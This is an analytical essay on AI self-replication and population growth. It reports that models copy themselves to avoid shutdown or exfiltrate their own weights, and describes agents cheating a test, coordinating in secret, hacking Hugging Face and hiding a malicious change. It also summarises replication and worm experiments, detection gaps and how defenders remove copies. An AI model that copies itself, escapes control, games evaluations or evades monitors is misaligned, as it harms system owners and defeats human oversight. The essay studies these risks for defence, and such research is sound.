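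RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, also covers separate tasks instead of the whole process, as the companies' tests had. The tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of their developer's control, installing them on new computers, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But the score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of single attempts would reach 50 per cent. A long process also has more points at which it can fail. If four steps each work half the time, independently of one another, all four work together only about 6 per cent of the time.

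The institute later reported that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and copying together. Their AI systems had to break into a server, install a complete copy of a model and its scaffolding there, and get the copy to answer questions. The group ran more than a thousand trials.

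| Model | Released | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 33% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months because the models got better at installing large software on an unfamiliar machine. Better hacking contributed almost nothing, since Claude Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It moved the weights across in only eight of those runs and ended with a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and usually moved the weights, but then seldom got the copy to respond. Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of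 the remaining steps.

In the Claude and GPT runs, the models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because the companies keep Claude's and GPT's weights on their own servers. These runs are therefore not strictly self-replication. This matters for growth because the next generation would have only Qwen's ability, so the success rate would fall from Claude's 81 per cent to 19 per cent. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

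The open-weight models copied themselves, and their copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the group gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The group then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

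This shows that a chain is possible but not that it is reliable. When the group tested each stage many times, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first stage, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Each stage had a different target, so the fall does not show that copies get worse. At the second stage, too, most failures came after the break-in, as the model took control of the target in 94 per cent of runs.

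### A worm on 33 machines

A chain of three machines leaves out the competition for targets that slowed real worms such as Slammer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led from the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) put an AI-driven worm into a sealed imitation of a company network with 33 servers, workstations and smart devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained control of 23 machines on average and set up running copies of itself on 20 of them. The longest line of descent had seven generations.

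The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which fits on a single high-end chip, to examine each machine and devise an attack. The worms of 1988 and 2003 instead carried a fixed list of flaws. The researchers also gave three machines flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. When the worm could read published information about those flaws, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw would therefore block only some of its routes.

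Only 44 per cent of the worm's attacks worked. Most failures occurred because the model wrote faulty code after choosing a sensible plan. Different copies made up for this by retrying machines where earlier copies had failed. The copies also shared what they had learned, which gave a larger group advantages over a single copy. This effect is central to Crawley and Tanaka's mathematical model.

Guan and colleagues made the worm's task easier in several ways. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. Because small models kept making errors during installation, the researchers also wrote tools that did most of that work, leaving the model mainly to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, 88 per cent of the machines that the worm controlled ended up running a copy.

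Most of the copies had no model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip, and copies on the others sent queries to a model elsewhere. In the main runs, that model ran on a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided, partly because they had only 30 chips for the whole project. This skipped the step of setting up a working model on a new machine, which the researchers tested separately. The worm succeeded in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The shared pool may have made the worm seem to spread faster than it would have from a single stolen chip.

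The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of exponential growth. However, exponential growth could easily be hard to detect in a small network, because copies soon run out of easy targets.

### Television boxes

Anthropic based its October 2026 warning on tests of whether an AI system could run on household gadgets. These gadgets are common and inexpensive, unlike servers with AI chips, which owners watch because they are scarce and valuable. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), expected a population of such AI systems to double over a period of days.

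Their team bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token per second, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. GPT-5 usually used at least 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work. Producing that many tokens on the boxes would take more than two days.

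In a separate experiment on spreading, the team released a worm on one of eight cloud computers that were set up to behave like Android devices and made easy to break into. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

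GLM-5.2 could not run on television boxes. Its weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Newkirk, 2026, *GLM-5.2*), so just storing them uncompressed would take nearly 400 boxes. The trial therefore showed how skilled a small model would need to be, and separate evidence showed that small models can run on the hardware. No model has yet been both skilled enough and small enough. Zhou and Freeman projected from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

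Small models may need less improvement than this comparison suggests. Nolan reports that when they left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to the weights.

### How capable the models were

None of the models in these experiments was human-level. All were older or smaller than the leading models of November 2026, which also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Qwen3.6-27B, which made the chain across three continents, is small by current standards. These results are the best experimental support for the claim that reproduction needs only certain abilities, and they suggest that those abilities arrive well before human-level AI.

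General ability still helps models copy themselves. Across the 32 models in the Fudan study, the correlation between replication success and the score on a broad test of AI ability was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. No model that scored below 39 succeeded, but models from mid-2024 were already able to pass that threshold.

People also supplied some of the intelligence. Guan and colleagues argue that small models reason well enough to attack a network but lack the necessary knowledge, which their scaffolding supplied. They also divided the work into phases and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing. A model needs less ability if a person has already organised the task, just as Slammer needed none. So these systems support the claim about reproduction, but a system that had to design its own scaffolding would probably need to be considerably more capable.

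### From success rates to growth

In Palisade's demonstration, each copy makes exactly one more and then stops. Ten steps of this would produce ten new copies. If every existing copy made another at each step, there would be 1,024 in all. A chain has a reproduction number of only 1, so it grows linearly however fast it moves, and a single failure ends it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a copy makes k attempts before something removes it, the reproduction number is

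R = k × p

and the population grows only if k is greater than 1/p. (This is Crawley and Tanaka's formula for the case where each success adds one system.)

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for R above 1 | R if each copy makes ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 0.6 |
| 19% | 6 | 1.9 |
| 33% | 4 | 3.3 |
| 81% | 2 | 8.1 |

At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs just over three attempts on average to produce one new copy, and at 6 per cent it needs nearly seventeen. Defenders who removed each copy after its tenth attempt would have stopped a population with Claude Opus 4's 6 per cent rate, but not one with the 33 per cent rate of a small open-weight model a year later.

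Palisade's replications took between 30 and 60 minutes each. At one attempt an hour, a copy with a 33 per cent success rate would have to survive for only four hours for R to exceed 1. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies notice an intruder. A copy that survived that long could make 240 attempts, for an R of about 79. If nothing removed any copies, their number would double every two and a half hours and pass a million in about two days.

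That calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, and this is where it fails. In the experiments, the researchers gave the system a suitable machine. In the world outside, most machines would be too secure to enter or too weak to run the model. If only a fraction f of the machines that a copy tries are suitable, then

R = k × f × p

If f were one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, and p were 33 per cent, a copy would need more than 3,000 attempts. At an hour each, these would take over four months, far longer than the ten days before a typical discovery. But a copy might recognise an unsuitable machine in a minute, in which case 3,000 checks would take only about two days. Slammer spread despite a far lower success rate because each probe took so little time. Growth therefore depends on the number of suitable machines and on how quickly a copy can rule out the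 rest, and no published experiment has measured either. Air and colleagues agree that finding servers that are both open to attack and able to run the model is probably the main obstacle.

The Toronto experiment followed whole populations, but it cannot fill this gap. Every copy except the original has exactly one parent. An average run ended with a population of 21.4, including the original, so 20.4 members were copies and the average member had 0.95 successors. Any finished outbreak in a closed network gives a figure just below 1, however strong or weak the worm is. To learn whether growth would take off, researchers would have to measure the early generations in a network too large for the worm to fill.

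Television boxes are the opposite case, with many suitable devices but slow copying. If "days" means three days per doubling, one copy would become a million after 20 doublings, or about 60 days, if nothing intervened. One more doubling would match the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap television boxes, so the limit on the number of copies would be high.

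A network as large as Kimwolf, with two million boxes, would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, Stanciuc reports, or roughly one part in 375,000 of the world's stock at the start of 2026. Qwen3.5-122B needs two such chips in Palisade's set-up, so the whole network would have the computing power of 20 servers. It could still do harm, as ordinary botnets do when they flood websites with traffic, and it would be hard to clear out, but it could not do the work of the enormous AI workforce that Karnofsky describes.

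### Weights, agents and text files

A copied AI system may have its own model or depend on one that runs elsewhere. If a system uses a model on OpenAI's servers and copies only its scaffolding, OpenAI can stop the original and all the copies by shutting off the model. Copies that have their own weights can't all be stopped this way, which is why Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models. The Toronto worm was designed to fall between these cases, since many copies shared a few models but could switch to another if one disappeared.

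Some AI worms copy only a piece of text, rather than weights or scaffolding. The text causes an agent to pass it on to other agents. Many companies and individuals now run AI agents that keep notes and settings in files and reread them each time they start. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies attacks that spread through such files. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, a widely used agent platform, with five different models, all on the researchers' own isolated network. The attacks succeeded 63 per cent of the time overall and continued from one agent to the next.

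Text can spread much faster than a model. Palisade's larger Qwen model takes up 119 gigabytes, about 12 million times as much as a 10-kilobyte text file, and the text needs no new hardware because each victim already has a model running. But spreading text does not increase the number of AI workers, so it cannot cause a population explosion by itself. The text takes over agents that people have already set up, so it can spread only to those that are vulnerable, and the companies that run their models may be able to block it.

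The 63 per cent success rate for text and the 33 per cent rate for weights measure different things, though reports of "self-replicating AI" often cover both. The text worm spreads through existing AI systems without adding to their number.

### Ability and inclination

In the main trials of all these studies, people told the AI system to spread, so the trials measured whether it could do so. An AI system that can copy itself may never try unless told to.

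There is some evidence that AI systems are inclined to copy themselves, but it comes from unusual situations. Pan and colleagues gave a system an unrelated task and let it discover that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure in their work. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without that training, the figure was 0.5 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, however, saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models' ability to copy themselves rose sharply.

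These findings are compatible. Current models do not seem to look for chances to copy themselves, but some will do it if a situation gives them a reason. Air and colleagues expect the risk to grow as developers train models to pursue long projects, since a system that stays running is more likely to finish one.

Whether a model is inclined to copy itself matters less if a person tells it to. Criminals and governments already release worms, and they would only have to give a model the instruction. Some models refused it. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs at the first step of the chain, in none at the second and in 78 per cent at the third, so its refusals depended heavily on the details of the request. If refusals are counted as failures, its success rate at the first step falls from 19 to 7 per cent, and a copy would need 14 attempts instead of six to keep the population growing.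 But anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse, so refusals offer little protection against a determined user.

### Weak targets and visible traffic

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study the day after it appeared. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline suggested.

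He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman themselves called their tests simplified and presented the rest as a projection. The missing password is a less serious flaw than it seems, because Kimwolf had already found a way into two million real devices without any AI. The test examined the uncertain part, which was whether a model could install itself and continue from there. Ordering the model to spread is not a flaw in a test of ability.

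The same objection applies more strongly to the experiments on servers. Palisade's targets each had a single, simple flaw and no defences, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that AI hacking is improving separately, and that their contribution was to show what can follow a break-in. This is reasonable, but their 33 and 81 per cent are success rates against unusually easy targets. Against a well-run company, p could be close to zero. Guan and colleagues similarly concede that a real network would have a few weak machines scattered among many strong ones. For safety, they also gave the worm no means of hiding, so in that respect it was less dangerous than a criminal's version would be.

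The sceptics' most practical objection is that a copy that brings its own weights has to move tens or hundreds of gigabytes, which is hard to conceal. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move such files all the time, that the copies in their tests used no single method of transfer, and that a new copy could appear every hour, faster than people can respond. This reply is strong for data centres but much weaker for homes, where a television box has no ordinary reason to send a huge file to someone else's oven. Anthropic's researchers noted that internet providers could detect such transfers and cut off the infected customers. With a day or more between copies, the providers would have far longer to act than network operators had against Slammer.

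## Whether growth would continue against resistance

An internet provider can slow the growth of a population of AI copies by cutting off infected customers, but the population shrinks only if copies disappear faster than new ones appear. The outcome also depends heavily on who wants the copies to exist. A company will readily delete software installed by an intruder, but it has good reason to hesitate before deleting AI workers that earn it money.

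### Removal as a rate

Let b be the number of new working copies that an average copy makes per day, and r the fraction of existing copies that defenders remove per day. Then

dN/dt = (b − r) × N

and the population grows only while b exceeds r. An average copy survives for 1/r days, so its reproduction number is b/r.

Suppose each copy makes another every five days, so b is 0.2. This rate is much slower than in the laboratory tests, to allow for the time a copy would spend looking for a suitable machine. The outbreak starts with 1,000 copies.

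| Average time before removal | Reproduction number | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 | 403,000 |
| 6 days | 1.2 | 7,400 |
| 5 days | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | 0.8 | 50 |

Defenders who cut the average from six days to four would turn growth into decline, even though the copies would be no worse at copying themselves. If the defenders began at ten days and reached four only on the sixtieth day, they would need another four months to bring the population back down to 1,000.

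The equation assumes that removals keep pace with the population, so that ten times as many copies means ten times as many removals. This is reasonable for automatic measures such as a software update. It is wrong for teams of investigators, who can handle only so many cases a day. If they can remove at most M copies a day, then

dN/dt = b × N − M

and the population outruns them once it exceeds M/b. With b at 0.2, a team that can remove 1,000 copies a day will clear any outbreak smaller than 5,000 and lose control of any that is larger. An outbreak that grows as in the top row of the table passes that size after 16 days.

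### How people contained epidemics and worms

Health authorities can shorten the time in which an infected person infects others, which raises r, or protect people who have not caught the disease, which lowers b. In 2003 they stopped the first SARS virus after about 8,000 known cases, mostly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. People with SARS spread it mainly once they were clearly ill, so authorities could isolate them in time. The same measures only slowed COVID-19, because people often infect others before they feel ill. An AI copy that can reproduce within an hour or so, in a company that takes ten days to notice intruders, has a much greater advantage than the COVID-19 virus because it can reproduce many more times before it is detected.

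If each case would otherwise lead to R others, growth stops once more than 1 − 1/R of the possible hosts are immune. When R is 4, that threshold is 75 per cent. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the last natural infection was in 1977. The virus had no animal hosts to return from, and it changed so little that the vaccine kept working.

A software patch acts like a vaccine, but it can fall far short of stopping a worm. Conficker began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and it infected millions of machines. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of the web addresses from which the worm got its instructions, so its makers could no longer use it, but this cleaned none of the machines. Six years later, nearly a million were still infected, although the makers had abandoned the worm and the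 patch was free.

Conficker survived because removal rates varied. Administrators of well-run networks removed it quickly, but on neglected machines the removal rate was close to zero. An average over all machines would hide this difference. A population of AI copies could likewise decline overall but survive on neglected machines, then spread again when someone connected new vulnerable ones.

Patches and filters depend on defenders knowing the replicator's method, so they work less well against one that adapts, such as the AI-driven worm in the Toronto experiment. An adaptive replicator can infect machines that were protected against its earlier methods, just as influenza can infect people who were immune to the previous winter's strain.

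Other defences do not depend on how the replicator got in. A machine without power or a network connection cannot spread anything, however clever the software on it. Owners can wipe machines and restore them from clean backups. Companies that rent out computers can check who their customers are. These measures disrupt the owner's work more than a patch does, but an AI system has no easy way to adapt to the loss of its hardware.

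Copies of one model also share habits, which can make them easier to detect. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours, German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites where the agents had posted. He had his own AI agent search for the odd names they gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites.

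### Copies that nobody authorised

Unauthorised copies must run on other people's computers, and the owners have a reason to remove them. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, describes how such copies might multiply anyway. In mid-2026 a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, and people send out copies with some money and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 are running by November 2026. Some 70 per cent focus on earning money, which they spend mostly on more computing power, and another 20 per cent work on cyberwarfare. Governments pursue the most harmful ones but could eliminate all the copies only by shutting down most data centres. The population reaches about a million in early 2027.

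By mid-2027 it has reached only 1.7 million. So even in this scenario, growth slows sharply within a few months, reaching a saturation point where shortages make further growth difficult.

November 2026 has passed, and nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of any size, let alone 100,000. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. AI systems have broken into computers they had no permission to use and broken out of the environments where their developers meant to confine them, but neither adds copies to the population. The scenario needed full escape on a large scale, with copies running where their developers could not switch them off. Sourbut describes full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

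The recorded damage is also small compared with the scenario's, in which rogue AIs disrupt power grids, water treatment plants and ports by November, though most of their attacks fail. *Rogue AI*, an essay on the summer's incidents, mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a group of open-source agents.

Some copies may be earning money while avoiding attention. The scenario's definition of rogue also includes systems that nobody controls but that still pay their earnings to the person who launched them, and these would be hard to tell from ordinary automated businesses. But under the scenario, the world would be feeling the consequences by November, and a population of 100,000 would probably have left more traces than volunteers and journalists have found.

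The scenario was nearly right about what models would be able to do. By the spring of 2026, small open-weight models could break into weak servers and install working copies of themselves, but no population of such copies has appeared. Suitable machines may be too scarce, defenders may be quick enough, or nobody may have seriously tried to release such a system. Either of the first two explanations would be some evidence that resistance can limit growth, but if nobody has tried, that resistance has not yet been tested.

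Cost would probably not have prevented 100,000 copies from running. By Denain and colleagues' central estimate, one H100 chip can support about 15 digital workers, so 100,000 copies would need about 7,000 chips. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, they would cost about $120 million a year, or $3.30 a day per copy. The estimate of workers per chip could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in either direction, but even with a tenth as many workers, each copy would cost $33 a day, less than a competent programmer earns in an hour.

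In 2024, METR analysed how rogue agents might support themselves. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, it found no decisive barriers to their multiplying at scale, possibly to the equivalent of millions of people. PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, says METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups that hid well. However, the absence of a decisive barrier does not make growth likely. Several partial barriers can together hold the reproduction number below 1, and a copy running on a rented computer can lose it if the owner ends the rental.

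### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their developers' wishes took place in July 2026. It involved many agents and a real attack, but no self-replication. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the case from about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning.

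On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

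The agents were trying to fool the program that would score them, and some tried to learn how it worked from data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers in an attack that involved about 700 agents.

The message board gained members much as a text worm does, by drawing in agents that were already running. OpenAI had launched all of them, so in the model's terms it supplied b. More arrived when it started new batches on 10 and 11 July.

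OpenAI's decisions also largely determined r. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell steeply, and the company cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. Independent copies would not have had a single owner who could do this.

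Removal was much less effective when it left the agents running. CovertSwarm, a security company, recounts that after the agents overloaded the shared store, OpenAI revoked their credentials, deleted the messages and rebuilt the service. Within days the agents had another channel. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) repeats a description of the whole summer as a series of secret AI "civilizations" that began, ended and began again. OpenAI had removed the agents' means of communication but left in place the impossible tasks that made communication useful to them.

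How fast a company can respond depends on whether it knows something is wrong. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that when OpenAI learned its agents had left some 18,000 posts on the public wiki, their activity plummeted within a day. Simonnet points out in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Anthropic and Meta did not notice their own agents' break-ins, which came to light through a review of 141,000 past test runs and a message from a testing partner. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened their containment quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do. In the model, late detection means a low r, even for a company that can delete every copy in minutes.

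### Copies that people pay for

Authorised copies are by far the more plausible route to a large population, because they do not have to hide and people buy hardware for them. The chips that OpenAI used to serve its models could already do the work of millions of people on some tasks. At the same rate, a million unauthorised copies would need about 70,000 H100 chips. That is less than half a per cent of the world's stock, but a few companies own most of that stock and watch it closely. Unauthorised copies might persist for years on neglected computers, as the Conficker worm did, without becoming numerous enough to rival a human workforce.

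Holden Karnofsky also expects people to do most of the work of increasing the number of AI systems, because doing so is profitable. His Cold Takes essay describes a scenario in which AI systems that intend to turn against people behave well most of the time and wait for an opportunity, while their numbers and economic role grow. Scattered incidents occur, but people keep using AI. He thinks a large population of AI systems working together could probably secure itself against shutdown.

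Authorised copies can be switched off, but doing so becomes more expensive as they become more useful. Suppose a company's copies earn $10 million a day, and it sees an ambiguous sign that something is wrong with them. Stopping them all for a week to investigate would cost $70 million in lost earnings. If one warning in fifty is real, the company would lose $3.5 billion, on average, for each real problem it finds. That might be worth it to society if the problem is serious enough, but the company bears the cost, and its customers may move to a rival that did not stop.

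The *Rogue Replication Timeline* extends this to companies that only rent out computers. In the story, providers that make large profits from rogue AIs oppose a rule that would make them check customers' identities. One provider realises that its customers are copies of a stolen model. If it told the authorities, it would probably lose the equipment without compensation, so somebody there copies the model and sells access to it. The events are fictional, but the incentive is realistic, and governments could weaken it by compensating providers that come forward.

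The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence of how firmly a company would act against a profitable system. OpenAI deactivated a research model that it had not intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, was already public, and the investigators were still using it in August to analyse the evidence. There were sound reasons to treat the two differently, since Sol had played a small part and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It would be harder for a company to act against a best-selling model that had played the main part.

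Farmers profit from their flocks but still cull whole flocks to stop bird flu, because governments require it and often pay compensation, and because a flock is easy to replace. Digital workers are even easier to replace if a safe older version exists. Profit therefore makes owners less willing to shut them down but doesn't rule it out. Owners are least willing when they can't go back to an older version because a hospital or bank has built its daily work around the newest one.

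Authorised copies can also become unauthorised ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR study of four leading AI companies found that their models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", meaning small groups of agents that pursue their own goals on the company's machines. METR also judged that these groups could not have avoided human detection indefinitely. A large legitimate population would make them harder to spot, but it would also leave less room for unauthorised copies, because more machines would already be busy with paying work. Karnofsky points out that if people run few AI systems, a single one that copies itself meets little competition for servers.

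### Coordination, defenders and mistakes

A million copies would be much easier to resist if they got in each other's way than if they worked together. Evidence that copies can cooperate without being designed to came in July 2026, when agents on the message board shared out work, appointed successors and used words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared tools. Before that year, it was reasonable to doubt that they would. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Of 533 agents on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. One agent refused after concluding that the others' uploads were malicious.

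The conditions favoured cooperation because nearly all the agents ran the same model and faced the same kind of test. One of OpenAI's researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Even so, they duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Agents that aim to cheat on a test have no obvious reason to keep cooperating once it is over. But the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that if email and shared documents replaced the software store, and people's personal AI assistants replaced the test agents, one would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

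If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might hold one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help if the AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to act together, because the contest is then between all AI and all people. This is correct, but it assumes that the systems would coordinate, which is in doubt. Systems from rival companies, with different training and owners, have much less in common than 1,200 copies on one board.

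Defenders have also started to use AI. Wiedermann-Möller used it to trace the wiki posts. Defenders will usually have more chips than intruders, and they can walk into the building and pull out a cable.

But AI defenders have weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, to read far more material than people could. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was investigating. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software. The researchers did not catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, so a defender built on it might share their blind spots or take their side. A company could reduce this risk by using a different developer's model for its defence.

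Human-level planners also make the kinds of mistakes people make, and the July agents made a large one. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret code that would prove success on any of their tasks. They didn't use it because they believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, but OpenAI had never set up that check. They could have submitted the code and passed. Instead, they spent days on increasingly elaborate schemes, including the attack on Hugging Face. The false belief spread through the board along with the useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents acted on it.

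*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on why no person has ever taken over the world, argues more broadly that such limits matter. Ambitious people run out of skill, money or luck, and others combine against anyone who gains too much. A human-level AI would face most of the same obstacles, and many similar systems would already have taken the easy opportunities. Until it can copy itself, an AI is also easier to delete than a person is to kill.

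A reader of the essay imagined a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping the attempt, and suggested that one of a thousand AIs might get past them all. A single AI would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000), so the chance that at least one of a thousand would succeed is only 4 per cent. With a million AIs, at least one success would be almost certain. However, this calculation treats the attempts as independent, when copies of one model tend to fail at the same obstacle for the same reason, and each failure warns the defenders.

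Taking over the world is also much harder than staying on some of its computers. The Conficker worm stayed on computers for years with no ability to plan, and criminal groups do the same with ordinary human abilities. Sourbut notes that cybercrime already does trillions of dollars of damage a year, yet calls it largely manageable. A population of error-prone AI copies could become a similar chronic nuisance that defenders keep small but never completely remove.

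## Whether a large population of human-level AIs is already a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for a superintelligence made entirely of ordinary minds, if there are enough of them and they work together well. A large population of AI copies might therefore qualify, even if each copy makes ordinary human mistakes. If a population explosion would produce a superintelligence of this kind, it is misleading to say that AI could grow explosively without superintelligence.

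### Bostrom's three forms

The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki summarizes Bostrom's definitions of the forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) describes a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works much faster. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far more intelligent. The third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields.

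To count as a superintelligence, a population of AIs has to do much better than existing cognitive systems, which include companies, governments and scientific communities as well as individual people. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence, although its inhabitants are no cleverer than people on Earth.

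Nobody expects AI populations of that size soon. The copies in Karnofsky's estimate would work about as many hours as a quarter of the world's working-age population. That many workers would transform an economy, but they would not vastly outperform humanity through numbers alone. But the copies might also think many times faster than people and cooperate much more closely. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that better organisation improves a collective intelligence, as extra members do.

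A few million human-level AIs would therefore be a very large workforce, but several hundred million fast and well-organised ones would probably be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. A growing population could become one without any of its members improving. "Without superintelligence" is therefore accurate only in the sense that no single AI has to be superintelligent.

### A million graduates and one fast thinker

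A million copies of one competent graduate, all able to message one another, would do a million years' work in a year. They could read a million scientific papers in the time one person takes to read one, or audit every company in a country at once. But each copy would have read only one of the papers, and nobody would notice a connection between two papers unless the copies that had read them compared notes.

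The same graduate could instead be a single mind running a thousand times faster. A three-year doctorate would take about 26 hours if it involved only reading and thought. A five-second pause in a conversation would give the graduate nearly an hour and a half to think of an answer. Everything the graduate learned would be in one mind, as far as memory allowed. But the outside world would seem extremely slow, and an overnight experiment would feel like a wait of more than a year.

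The million graduates have a thousand times as much total thinking time as the one fast mind, so it is fairer to compare the fast mind with a thousand copies. *Superintelligence 5* gives three reasons to prefer speed: a group needs work that it can divide, it spends effort on communication, and it can't finish any single piece of work as quickly. The fast mind could also imitate the group by giving a thousandth of its time to each of a thousand jobs. Human groups benefit from their members' variety, but copies of one graduate vary very little.

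A large population of human-level AIs, or a single one that thinks very fast, might not be able to do what requires a better mind. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. Neither a million dogs nor one dog with a thousand times as long to think could prove Pythagoras's theorem. If some ideas are as far beyond human-level minds as geometry is beyond a dog, adding copies or speeding them up will not be enough to discover those ideas.

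The comparison with dogs may exaggerate the problem, because people can make a lot of progress in small steps by writing down partial results, checking them and building tools, though somebody still has to choose the steps. A million copies can make up for poor judgement by trying a million ideas if a computer can check the answers, but if recognising a good answer takes the same judgement as finding one, they won't know which answers to keep.

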